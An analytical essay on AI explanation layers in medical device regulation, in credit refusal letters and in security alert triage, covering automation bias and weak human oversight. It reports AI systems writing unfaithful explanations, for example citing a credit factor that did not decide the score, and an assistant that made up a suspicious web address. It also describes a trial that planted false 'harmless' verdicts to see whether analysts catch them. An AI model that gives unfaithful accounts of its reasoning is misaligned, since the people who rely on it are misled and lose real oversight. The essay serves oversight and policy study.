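1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms, a single laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations, without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
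4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

Under the third criterion, software may list and rank options, but it may not issue a specific directive. Applied strictly, this would push developers to add bad options to a list when only one is good. FDA therefore intends to use "enforcement discretion" when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The software is still legally a device, but the agency doesn't plan to enforce the device requirements. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

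Software that gives similar advice can count as a device if the decision is urgent. FDA notes that automation bias can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem when no alert appears. The agency considers the bias worse when a decision is urgent, because the user has too little time to weigh other information. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision therefore fails the fourth criterion, however well its advice is explained. FDA lists software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as a device. A layer that writes "Start antibiotics and fluids now" for the invented patient in the emergency department would almost certainly be a device too.

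The same reasoning applies to mortality predictions. FDA would regulate software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements and guides immediate escalation of care, but not software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant to help with planning. It would probably also regulate a commercial version of the intensive-care pipeline if staff used it to decide on urgent treatment.

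The 2026 guidance is looser than its predecessor in one respect. According to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, FDA removed its discussion of automation and urgency as factors in deciding whether software merely supports a recommendation. The practical effect may be modest, because both factors still count under the fourth criterion and software has to meet all four criteria.

### When an image becomes a sentence

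Software that analyses a mammogram is a device, but a written account of the findings can count as medical information, and a second program that reads that account is not analysing an image. FDA's examples are a radiologist's report that "a BIRADS category 4 lesion is present" (a suspicious finding on the standard scale) and a summary of the output of legally marketed detection software, such as "twelve CAD annotations are present" (CAD stands for computer-aided detection).

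A reasonable argument for this boundary is that the detection software is itself a regulated device, and it would be odd to regulate every program that later reads its results. But turning the image into text removes the evidence a reader would need to spot an error, because the sentence "one annotation is present" is the same whether the software marked a tumour or a fold of skin.

Suppose a 52-year-old woman has a routine mammogram, and marketed detection software marks one area of her left breast. An explanation layer receives a one-sentence summary of that result, along with her age and family history, and writes, "Recommend biopsy." Several details determine whether the layer falls outside device regulation.

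The language model has to work from text alone. If its builders also give it the mammogram, or a crop of the marked area, to improve its description, it analyses an image and is therefore a device. The hospital also has to follow the detection software's FDA-required labelling, which often describes such software as an aid for a radiologist who also reads the images. If the language model recommends a biopsy before any radiologist has looked at the images, the summary may no longer qualify as medical information.

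The wording "Recommend biopsy" creates another problem, because it offers only one option. After a radiologist reports a category 4 lesion, the developer can argue that biopsy is the only appropriate next step, since it is the usual one. A mark from detection software is much weaker evidence. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and the software marks 90% of the women with cancer and 10% of the women without it. It would then mark 4.5 women with cancer and 99.5 without, so the probability that a marked woman has cancer is:

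4.5 / (4.5 + 99.5) = 4.3%

Most of these women need somebody to look at the images again before anyone considers a biopsy. A layer that listed a radiologist's review, further imaging and biopsy as options would be easier to defend medically and under the third criterion.

FDA would use enforcement discretion for software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, provided that the recommendation follows clinical guidelines and a professional reviews and finalises it. But it treats software that lists follow-up options based on a patient's record, including her latest mammography report, as a device if the clinician can't review the basis for its recommendations. That is the only reason it counts as a device, since it doesn't analyse an image, make an urgent decision or give a single directive.

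A layer that recommends a biopsy could therefore escape device regulation in practice, but only if it works from a radiologist's finding, offers either several options or the one that guidelines clearly support, and shows the basis for its recommendation. A layer that goes straight from a mark made by software to "Recommend biopsy" is probably a device. The status of products in between is somewhat uncertain. In *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington welcomes FDA's radiology example but lists the agency's view of the wider range of documentation tools as an open question.

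### What a clinician would need to see

FDA's objections to the mammography software are a useful guide to what counts as showing the basis. The software doesn't disclose which information it takes from the record or which variables most influenced the recommendation. It also comes without details of its data, such as whether the developers validated it on separate cases and which patients those cases covered. For the biopsy layer, a clinician would need something from each stage of the pipeline:

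| Stage | What she needs to see | What it lets her check |
|---|---|---|
| Detection software | The mark on the image, and how often such marks turn out to be cancer | Whether the finding is likely to be real |
| Prompt | The record entries used, with their dates and any gaps | Whether an earlier mammogram is missing |
| Guideline | The relevant passage and its version | Whether the advice applies to this patient |
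| Language model | Which statements it added, and how it performed in tests of this task | Which parts of the narrative have no other support |

SHAP values alone would not be enough for clinicians. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with cardiovascular professionals. Most found SHAP charts intuitive once they understood them, but one clinician didn't know what a SHAP value was, and some wanted the charts to also show normal ranges. The FDA asks developers to avoid information overload and put the most relevant information first, so showing everything would not solve the problem.

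The "basis" of a language model's recommendation is also unclear. A conventional program that matches patients to a guideline recommends a biopsy because the patient matches, and it can display the match. A language model can cite the same guideline after reaching its recommendation in some other way. The clinician can still check whether the guideline supports a biopsy for this patient, and that may be enough to treat the patient well. But the clinician can't learn from the citation why the model recommended a biopsy for this patient and not for the previous one with the same finding.

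Another weakness of the fourth criterion is that it covers whether clinicians have the opportunity to review a recommendation, not how they use that opportunity. In the trial with medical students, explanations made wrong advice more persuasive, so a developer who adds a fuller explanation to satisfy FDA could increase the reliance that the criterion is meant to prevent. FDA mentions that some developers may need usability testing. A good test of an explanation layer would include wrong recommendations and measure how many of them clinicians catch.

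### The same system under EU law

EU law has no equivalent of the four criteria. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, prediction, prognosis or treatment. This applies whether the software analyzes images or text, and even if a clinician can review the basis for its output. In *Snitem* (2017), a case under the previous rules, the Court of Justice similarly held that software that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses is a device, even though it doesn't act on the body.

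A language model that recommends biopsies would be a device in the EU, even in the narrow form that might go unregulated in the United States. There is a stronger case that a model that only restates a score falls outside the EU regulation, which doesn't cover software that only stores or transmits data. That case is weaker if the manufacturer sells the whole pipeline as one diagnostic product.

Rule 11 of the regulation determines how strictly the EU regulates the software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Read literally, the rule would put the intensive-care pipeline in class III. An outside body must assess devices in all three classes, and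 that requirement generally also makes an AI system high-risk under the AI Act. The European Commission proposed revising the device regulation, including Rule 11, in December 2025.

Hospitals that build their own software can avoid some of these requirements. The regulation lets a health institution make a device for its own use if, among other conditions, it shows that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs.

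General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes one that a European university hospital built into its Epic records system. In five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information or get help with documentation. A clinician could also paste in a risk score and ask what to do about it. Her question wouldn't make the assistant a medical device, because device status depends on the intended purpose, but she would be using it to explain a score when nobody had assessed it for that use.

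## Credit decisions

A language model can write a memo about a loan application for a loan officer to read before deciding, and this memo can change the decision. The model can also write the letter that a refused applicant receives afterwards, which can misreport the decision but not change it.

*LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (Cheng, Wang and Ghose, 2026) describes a typical mortgage application, in which an AI system proposes approval or refusal, a loan officer reviews the proposal and decides, and the applicant receives the decision with an explanation. The officer needs precise evidence about risk, while the applicant needs plain, polite language. The researchers warn that asking a language model to write for a different reader can change its decision as well as its wording. Their results suggest that this happens. GPT-5's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1,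 was 0.730 when it wrote for experts and 0.771 when it wrote for consumers, so it must have decided some applications differently.

To prevent this, they trained a small model with one set of added parameters for the decision and another for the tone. Its accuracy was 0.897 for experts and 0.893 for consumers, much closer but still not identical. Accuracy here means matching lenders' decisions in public mortgage records, so an accurate model would also copy the lenders' mistakes.

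That system uses a single model to make the prediction and write the explanation, so it is not a stacked pipeline. In a stacked pipeline, changing the reader can't change the score, but it can change what the memo emphasises, and the officer may act on that.

### Officers who skip the explanation

Loan officers may decide without reading an explanatory memo. *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises an experiment by the economist Alex Chan in which participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender. They allocated a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had classified one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see the risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they had the option.

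Participants who earned more if loans were repaid were more likely to look at the ratings and to avoid the explanations, especially if they knew the explanations could involve race and gender. In one condition that drew attention to fairness audits, they skipped explanations about 10 percentage points more often than participants with neutral pay. The gap almost vanished when Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details, so the participants paid for repayment seem to have been avoiding evidence of discrimination rather than extra reading.

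This complicates the worry that the person who formally decides reads only the prose, since more than half of Chan's participants never opened the explanation and so can't have been swayed by it. A lender could display the memo automatically, but loan officers with the same incentives as the participants might still skim the uncomfortable parts. The participants were also playing a role, whereas real loan officers may have to document their reasons.

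Chan's second experiment removed the conflict over fairness. Participants considered a loan that the AI had labelled high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. They said how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap was the reason. Then they learned that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. Their offers fell by 25.6%, although the explanation had become more useful.

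Some invented figures show why it was more useful. Suppose a lender refuses any loan with a risk of default above 15%, the high-risk label means a risk of 30%, and the employment gap is behind the label half the time. An officer who knows nothing about the certificate will refuse the loan whatever the explanation shows. If she knows about the certificate, she might lower the risk to 10% when the gap is behind the label, but leave it at 30% otherwise. Without the explanation, her estimate is:

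0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%

Without the explanation, the loan officer still refuses the loan, but with it she would approve the loan half the time. Participants raised their offers for the explanation, by 23.7%, only when someone took them through this reasoning. A memo that puts the main attributions at the top would give officers the information even if they didn't see its value.

### What a refusal letter must contain

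In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, those reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, explained in a letter to members of Congress that a lender can't simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

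Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender can't omit a principal reason, even if the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to creditworthiness. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a few words such as "card utilisation" may be enough, and ordinary software can produce them from the attributions. A language model adds readable prose and perhaps advice. Regulation B requires neither, and the model can introduce errors in both.

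Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 0.20. An applicant's score is 0.28, made up as follows:

0.28 = 0.12 (base value) + 0.14 (card utilisation) + 0.04 (recent credit applications) + 0.01 (length of credit history) − 0.03 (income)

Card utilisation is the share of her credit card limit that she is using, which the lender's data puts at 92%. The letter reads, "We could not approve your loan because your credit history is too short to show a reliable record of repayment." This sounds specific and plausible, but her four-year history contributed only 0.01. Subtracting that leaves a score of 0.27, which is still a refusal. Subtracting the contribution of card utilisation leaves 0.14, which would pass. (This is only rough arithmetic. To find out what score she would get with a lower balance, the lender would have to run the model again.)

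Given the wrong reason, she might wait years for her credit history to lengthen when she could have paid down the card. She also loses the chance to spot a mistake. Suppose she owes $920 on a card with a limit of $5,000, but the lender has an old limit of $1,000 on file. Her real utilisation is 18.4%, and she would have checked the lender's figure if the letter had mentioned utilisation.

An error like this is likely if the language model receives her details and the refusal but no attributions. Short credit history is a common reason for refusing loans, so it is a plausible guess. Geng and colleagues found that language models that had to guess a credit model's main factors usually got most of them wrong.

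### When two reasons are both defensible

The reasons in a rejection letter, even an accurate one, depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. The commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways of choosing reasons from a credit score. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with all applicants, or compared with those who only just passed.

The SHAP values above compare the applicant with all applicants, if the base value is their average score. Suppose applicants who only just passed have an average score of 0.19, with contributions of +0.10 for card utilisation, −0.02 for recent applications, zero for credit history and −0.01 for income. Subtracting these from the applicant's own contributions gives a different ranking of the factors.

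| Factor | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Recent credit applications | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Length of credit history | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Income | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Total difference in score | +0.16 | +0.09 |

Card utilisation is the main reason in one column and recent applications in the other, because people who narrowly pass also tend to have high card balances. A lender could defend either reason, but it would struggle to defend credit history. It should also use the same comparison in every letter, because if the language model chooses one each time, two similar applicants could receive different reasons.

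### When the officer refuses, not the score

Some lenders score an application first and then have a person review it. If the applicant passes the scoring but the reviewer refuses her, the commentary requires the reasons given to come from what the reviewer considered, even if the model scored the same factors.

Automatic letters can easily break this rule. Suppose another applicant passes with a score of 0.18, but the memo describes his three jobs in two years as a sign of "unstable income", and the officer refuses him because of it. Software then writes the letter from the attributions and wrongly gives the reason for the refusal as card utilisation, which had raised his score the most.

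The lender can avoid this by asking the officer for her reason before the language model drafts the letter. The letter will then be accurate, but the officer may still have taken her reason from the memo. If "unstable income" was the language model's own interpretation, the memo supplied the principal reason for refusing someone whom the predictive model had passed.

PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that when a consumer report contributes to a refusal, the lender must also identify the company that supplied it. Two people refused over the same rent history can therefore have different rights, depending on how the lender obtained the record. SHAP values don't include the origin of each input, so the builders have to add it to the prompt. The article also reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies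 for unfair lending practices. A refusal letter that accurately gives "rental history" as the reason wouldn't reveal whether that history was acting as a proxy.

Federal law does not extend the duty to give reasons to decisions about rental housing or access to a bank account, according to the National Consumer Law Center. In 2022 Wells Fargo had to pay $160 million to more than a million people for improperly freezing or closing accounts, largely because of an automated fraud detection system. A bank could add a language model to such a system and still give customers no reasons.

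### A pipeline that also gives advice

Simonae, Marcon and Casanova, in *Bridging AI and Ethics*, built a prototype that explains refusals of shop credit in plain language. It works in four steps:

1. An XGBoost model, trained on real retail credit data, assesses the application.
2. SHAP and a second method, LIME, identify the factors behind a refusal. LIME makes small changes to the applicant's data and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions.
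3. The system checks that the explanation of this case agrees with the predictive model's general pattern.
4. If they agree, a language model combines the results into one narrative, removes the jargon and advises the applicant on how to improve her chances.

The check in step 3 is meant to stop the language model from writing up a misleading explanation. But the explanation for an unusual credit refusal can still be correct. If length of credit history matters most for borrowers in general but card utilisation decided this woman's case, the system might withhold the narrative from someone who especially needs it.

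The researchers tested SHAP and LIME by removing the variables each method picked out and measuring how much the predictive model's performance fell. If accuracy dropped from 80% to 65%, for example, those variables mattered to the model. This is a reasonable test of the attributions, but it doesn't check the language model's narratives, so a narrative could cite the wrong factor for one applicant without affecting the result.

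The advice is even harder to validate. If the system advises the applicant to pay off half her card balance, it should rerun the predictive model with the lower balance instead of having the language model estimate her new score. Even then, the lender may have replaced the predictive model by the time she reapplies.

Few public sources document how lenders use such pipelines. Some banks use sophisticated models to improve underwriting, the assessment of whether to lend, according to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). This is evidence that they use AI to score loans, but it doesn't show that they use language models to explain the scores. No named lender appears to have published an evaluation of a language model explaining scores for live applications, so it is unclear how often the errors described here reach customers.

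### The withdrawn circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, used to explain how the duty to give reasons applies to AI. Its Circular 2022-03 stated that lenders couldn't excuse themselves by arguing that their technology was too complicated to understand. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders couldn't rely on a checklist of sample reasons when those reasons weren't accurate or specific. If an AI refused an applicant because of her profession, for example, the reason "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague.

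CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The National Consumer Law Center notes that the bureau withdrew them as part of a mass withdrawal unrelated to their merits. Lenders no longer have a clear statement that the duty covers complex models, but they are not exempt, because the duty comes from the Act and Regulation B.

*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a Circular 2026-03, dated May 2026, that closely resembles Circular 2022-03. Liput probably means the older circular. The National Consumer Law Center, writing three months later, discusses the withdrawn guidance without mentioning a replacement.

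The bureau amended Regulation B in 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on 21 July, none of which concerns refusal letters. One removes the "effects test", which allowed regulators to treat a lending practice as discriminatory because of its results. Without that test, evidence of why a lender refused particular people may matter more, and an inaccurate letter would hide some of that evidence.

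### What American bank supervisors check

Federal guidance on model risk treats a credit-scoring model differently from a language model that explains its scores. In April 2026 the three main banking agencies replaced guidance from 2011. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and a credit-scoring model fits that definition. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* confirms that the guidance covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic (able to take actions).

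The guidance excludes generative models because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank could therefore follow the guidance and validate its XGBoost model without ever testing the language model that writes the memos and letters. The agencies do expect existing governance practices to inform controls on generative tools, according to *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, and they plan to ask for public input on banks' use of generative AI. Even the parts of the guidance that cover credit scores aren't enforceable, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism for ignoring them.

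On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework that covers language models. The framework, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), takes its title from the Trump administration's term for AI. The OCC prepared it with help from AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework has six parts: the system's permitted purpose, the consequences of failure, controls, oversight, resilience, and evidence that the controls work. It lists explainability among the factors that may affect how risky a use is. The OCC warns that opaque systems can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a breach of the law.

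*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the framework is a resource for examiners and sets no new expectations for banks. A bank may classify each use of AI by its potential consequences, the transfer of agency and the degree of human oversight, instead of by how advanced the technology is. This is sensible, but it could make a memo look safer than it is. "Human in the loop" generally means that a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. An officer who approves every memo would seem to meet that definition, even if the memo largely determined her decision. Examiners could catch this if they judged "transfer of agency" by who has real authority over the decision.

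Better Markets, a non-profit group that campaigns for stricter financial oversight, criticised the framework in late November. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports three main objections. The group argues that the OCC fails to address AI models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, leaves out the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for risk, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

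The objection about inconsistency looks justified. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, examiners shouldn't treat AI as a separate risk category and banks needn't define a separate appetite for AI risk, yet a board "may" establish one. The OCC discusses boards, accountable executives and the people who own each use of AI, but only as arrangements a bank may choose, so it doesn't state who is ultimately responsible.

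Regulation B partly addresses the complaint about unexplained refusals, because it already requires American lenders to give refused applicants an explanation, and the OCC acknowledges that AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations. Better Markets has also called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models. The audits would probably add more than the guarantee, especially if auditors compared the refusal letters with the models' scores.

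In September 2026, state supervisors went further on generative AI by giving banks a clearer view of how examiners may assess it, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

### The explanation an EU applicant can demand

On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what an explanation of an automated credit assessment must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. CK used her right under the GDPR to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

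The judges held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation from the company of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her personal data to produce the result. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step, because she couldn't be expected to understand either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

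Dun & Bradstreet argued that a full explanation could expose trade secrets. The judges ruled that a company with this concern must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. National law can't automatically rule out disclosure when a trade secret is involved.

Explanations must be concise and intelligible, and language models write that kind of text well. But a fluent explanation can't meet the duty to explain if it is unfaithful. If card utilisation decided the score, a letter about credit history doesn't describe what the company actually applied. The applicant sees only the letter, and if it reads well, she has little reason to complain, so no authority may ever compare it with the score.

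The judges' suggestion about different data offers a practical safeguard. The company can run the predictive model again with one entry changed and put the result in the letter. For the applicant with a score of 0.28, the results might be as follows:

| Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history of eight years instead of four | 0.27 | Refuse |
| Card utilisation of 30% instead of 92% | 0.15 | Approve |

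These figures in the prompt would make it hard for the language model to write a letter that blamed her credit history, and ordinary software could check the finished letter against them. The company would still choose which changes to test, and if it changed only one entry at a time, it might miss the cause of a refusal that depends on several entries together.

The GDPR right concerns automated decisions. If a loan officer makes a real decision after reading a memo, the lender may argue that the right doesn't apply, although the *SCHUFA* judgment weakens that argument when the score largely determines the outcome. Article 86 of the AI Act closes part of this gap because it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the Act's listed high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness.

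| | Regulation B | GDPR access right | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who explains | The lender | Whoever is responsible for the automated decision, possibly a scoring company | The deployer, here the lender |
| Does it apply if an officer decides? | Yes | Only if the automated step still counts as the decision | Yes, if she decides on the basis of the system's output |
| What the explanation covers | Specific principal reasons | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

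Under Article 86, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already give her the same right. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but it depends on the Act's high-risk category, whose rules EU bodies agreed in May to delay. It is therefore uncertain when applicants can use it.

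The wording doesn't include "accurate" or "actually applied", but a lender could hardly argue that it permits a false reason, since a false reason explains no element of the decision. Omissions are a greater risk, because the lender has to judge which elements are "main".

The duty to explain the system's role could require more than the duty to give reasons. Suppose the officer who refused the man with three jobs writes to him, "We refused your application because of unstable income." This accurately reports her reason. To explain the system's role as well, the lender would have to add that a predictive model had passed him and that a language model wrote the memo describing his income as unstable. He could then dispute that description, perhaps by showing that each new job had paid more than the last.

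## Security operations

A security operations centre watches an organisation's computers and networks for break-ins. Detectors, which may be fixed rules or predictive models, raise an alert when activity looks suspicious, such as a login from an unusual country. An analyst then triages the alert by looking for other evidence about the event, and either closes it as harmless or escalates it for deeper investigation. Most alerts are harmless. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a detector can correctly match a suspicious pattern that is normal for the organisation.

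*AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that companies face more than 3,000 alerts a day, that two-thirds of security operations centres can't keep up, and that many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated. Builders have therefore added language models that gather evidence, summarise each alert and propose a verdict. According to Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey*, 79% of centres now use AI tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

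### How "likely benign" settles an alert

Suppose an invented centre receives 10,000 alerts a day, 20 of them from real attacks. It has 20 analysts who each work eight hours, and a proper investigation takes 15 minutes:

20 × 480 minutes / 15 minutes = 640 investigations a day

The analysts can investigate only 6.4% of the 10,000 alerts. One alert is for an accountant's laptop that ran a disguised command at 2 a.m. and contacted an unfamiliar server. The summary reads, "Likely benign. The command matches the IT department's nightly inventory script." To check this, the analyst would have to decode the command, look up the server and ask the IT department. With thousands of alerts waiting, she will probably close the alert.

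In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the analyst has formal authority (the right to decide) over every alert, but she can form her own view of at most 6.4% of them. If she follows the explanation layer's summary on the rest, that layer has real authority (effective control) over at least 93.6% of the decisions.

### One attack among 9,482 closed alerts

Now suppose the layer marks 95% of benign alerts and 5% of real attacks as benign, and the centre closes everything marked benign.

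| | Closed | Sent to an analyst | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign alerts | 9,481 | 499 | 9,980 |
| Real attacks | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Total | 9,482 | 518 | 10,000 |

This is a big improvement for the analysts. They have time to investigate all 518 remaining alerts, which include 19 of the 20 attacks. If they had picked 640 alerts at random, they would have seen only one or two attacks. (Real centres rank alerts by severity, so they would do better than that.)

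The closed attack is very hard to find, however. If the centre reviews a random 1% of closed alerts, about 95 a day, the review has a 1% chance of including the attack. If the layer closes one attack every day for a month, the reviews have a 74% chance of missing them all. Even if the layer failed completely and closed all 20 attacks, a day's review would miss them all 82% of the time.

Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. The layer classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 alerts correctly, or 95%. A program that closed every alert would be 99.8% accurate but miss every attack.

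Analysts notice at once when the system fails to close harmless alerts. The 499 that reach them take up about 125 hours of work a day, so they will complain and the builders will adjust the system. When the system wrongly closes an alert about a real attack, nobody complains unless someone discovers the break-in another way. *REFINE* (2026), which proposes a method for closing alerts automatically, similarly notes that a false alarm left open stays in the queue, while a missed attack may continue unhandled.

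Responding to the complaints can increase the hidden errors. Suppose the builders make the layer close 97% of benign alerts, and it then also closes 10% of attacks. The number of missed attacks doubles, but the analysts see only that their queue has shrunk from 518 alerts to 317 and that a larger share of those alerts are real.

### What analysts ask for

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over ten months from May 2023. In about 31% of the queries, analysts asked about commands, often just what a command does, and in another 22% they asked for help with writing. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%. The paper concludes that analysts used GPT-4 to interpret evidence and made the decisions themselves.

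That is true of formal authority, but an interpretation can determine the verdict. GPT-4 often inferred what a command was for and pointed out suspicious behaviour. In one reply, it wrote that a command was an attempt to log in as a particular user without a password. An analyst who reads that hardly needs to ask whether the command is suspicious. Singh and colleagues had no data on the accuracy of GPT-4's answers or of the analysts' investigations, so the 4% measures what analysts asked, not how much the answers influenced them.

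The analysts were volunteers at a single company. The set-up also encouraged them to ask GPT-4 about meaning, because the model had no access to the company's security systems and could not investigate an alert itself. Newer systems write a verdict whether or not anyone asks. In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, unrequested advice influenced people as much as advice they had asked for.

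Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied an assistant that looks up the evidence for an alert and drafts a closing report with a verdict and a recommended action. Two of the researchers worked as analysts at a large university's operations centre for 14 months and helped to build the assistant. Over the last four months, six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts. They reused at least part of its text in 91% of cases, but kept its verdict in 67% and its recommendation in 69%.

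The averages hide a large difference between verdicts. The figures for matching verdicts below follow from the study's other counts.

| Assistant's verdict | Alerts | Analyst filed the same verdict | Analyst removed the recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 10 |

When analysts changed a verdict, they nearly always made it milder, often with good reason. Fifteen of the "uncertain" alerts they closed as benign involved a type of network tunnel that the analysts knew students commonly set up, but the assistant did not have that information. The analysts never overruled any of the assistant's 38 benign verdicts. All 38 may have been correct, since most alerts are harmless, but nobody independently re-investigated them. Banstola and colleagues take the analysts' corrections as a sign that they did not trust the assistant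 too much, but the corrections mostly concern cases where the assistant raised a concern, so they are little evidence of how carefully analysts check reassuring reports.

Analysts sent the assistant a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 alerts. In one case it had made up a suspicious web address, and the analyst found out only by asking where the address came from. But they wanted evidence, and barely used the assistant until its builders attached screenshots of the pages it had consulted. By the last four weeks it handled almost half of the centre's alerts. A screenshot lets an analyst confirm a result without repeating the search, but it doesn't reveal which searches the assistant failed to run. The assistant also reads text that outsiders can influence, such as emails and file names, so its summary needs checking against the raw record.

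### Planting wrong verdicts

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested whether analysts notice when the agent wrongly labels an email benign. Microsoft ran the trial on its own product with 167 professional analysts. Each sorted 25 emails that employees had reported as possible phishing, meaning messages that trick people into revealing passwords or installing malicious software. One group saw the agent's verdict and could open its written explanation, while a control group saw neither. For some emails, Bono reversed the verdict and replaced the explanation with one that supported the wrong answer.

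| Planted verdict | Mistakes by analysts who saw it | Mistakes by the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless email marked malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious email marked harmless | 46% | 17% |

A false alarm made little difference, and the six-point gap was not statistically significant. A false reassurance nearly tripled the share of malicious emails that analysts missed, a clear case of automation bias. The trial can't show how much of this came from the explanation, because Bono changed the explanation and the verdict together.

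At the time of the trial, the product closed emails that it judged harmless without showing them to an analyst. Bono supports this practice, arguing that analysts mostly agree with those verdicts anyway and that reviewing them costs a lot of time. But the analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict still caught 54% of the malicious emails. The trial assumed that the agent finds 80% of malicious emails, which Bono describes as close to Microsoft's internal measurements. When the agent was right about a malicious email, analysts agreed 88% of the time. The share of malicious emails caught is therefore:

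closing "harmless" emails unseen = 0.80 × 0.88 = 70%

reviewing them as well = 0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.54 = 81%

Review would catch about 11 more of every 100 malicious emails, and probably more if the reviewers couldn't see the verdict. The control group caught 79% without any help, although its advantage over the 70% was not statistically significant after adjusting for experience. Whether review is worth the time depends on how much damage a missed email does. The trial also makes the 1% review in the invented centre look weaker, because if reviewers see the layer's verdict and miss 46% of wrongly closed attacks, the daily chance of catching the one attack falls to about 0.5%.

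AI can help analysts with alerts that get a full investigation. The Cloud Security Alliance found that analysts with an AI tool were 22–29% more accurate and 45–61% faster than those without one. IT Brief UK reports that the study randomly assigned 148 participants and that Dropzone AI, a corporate member of the alliance, supported the project. Both test scenarios involved alerts that somebody had already escalated, so the results don't apply to the decision to close an alert.

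### What triage agents may close

Several large vendors now sell agents that can close alerts. Microsoft has extended its phishing agent to some cloud and identity alerts, in preview. The agent starts work when an alert appears. It resolves alerts that it classifies as false positives and leaves those it classifies as real threats open for an analyst. It writes an explanation either way, but nobody has to read it before an alert closes. In November 2026 Microsoft also released Perception, a platform that coordinates several security agents, according to *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026).

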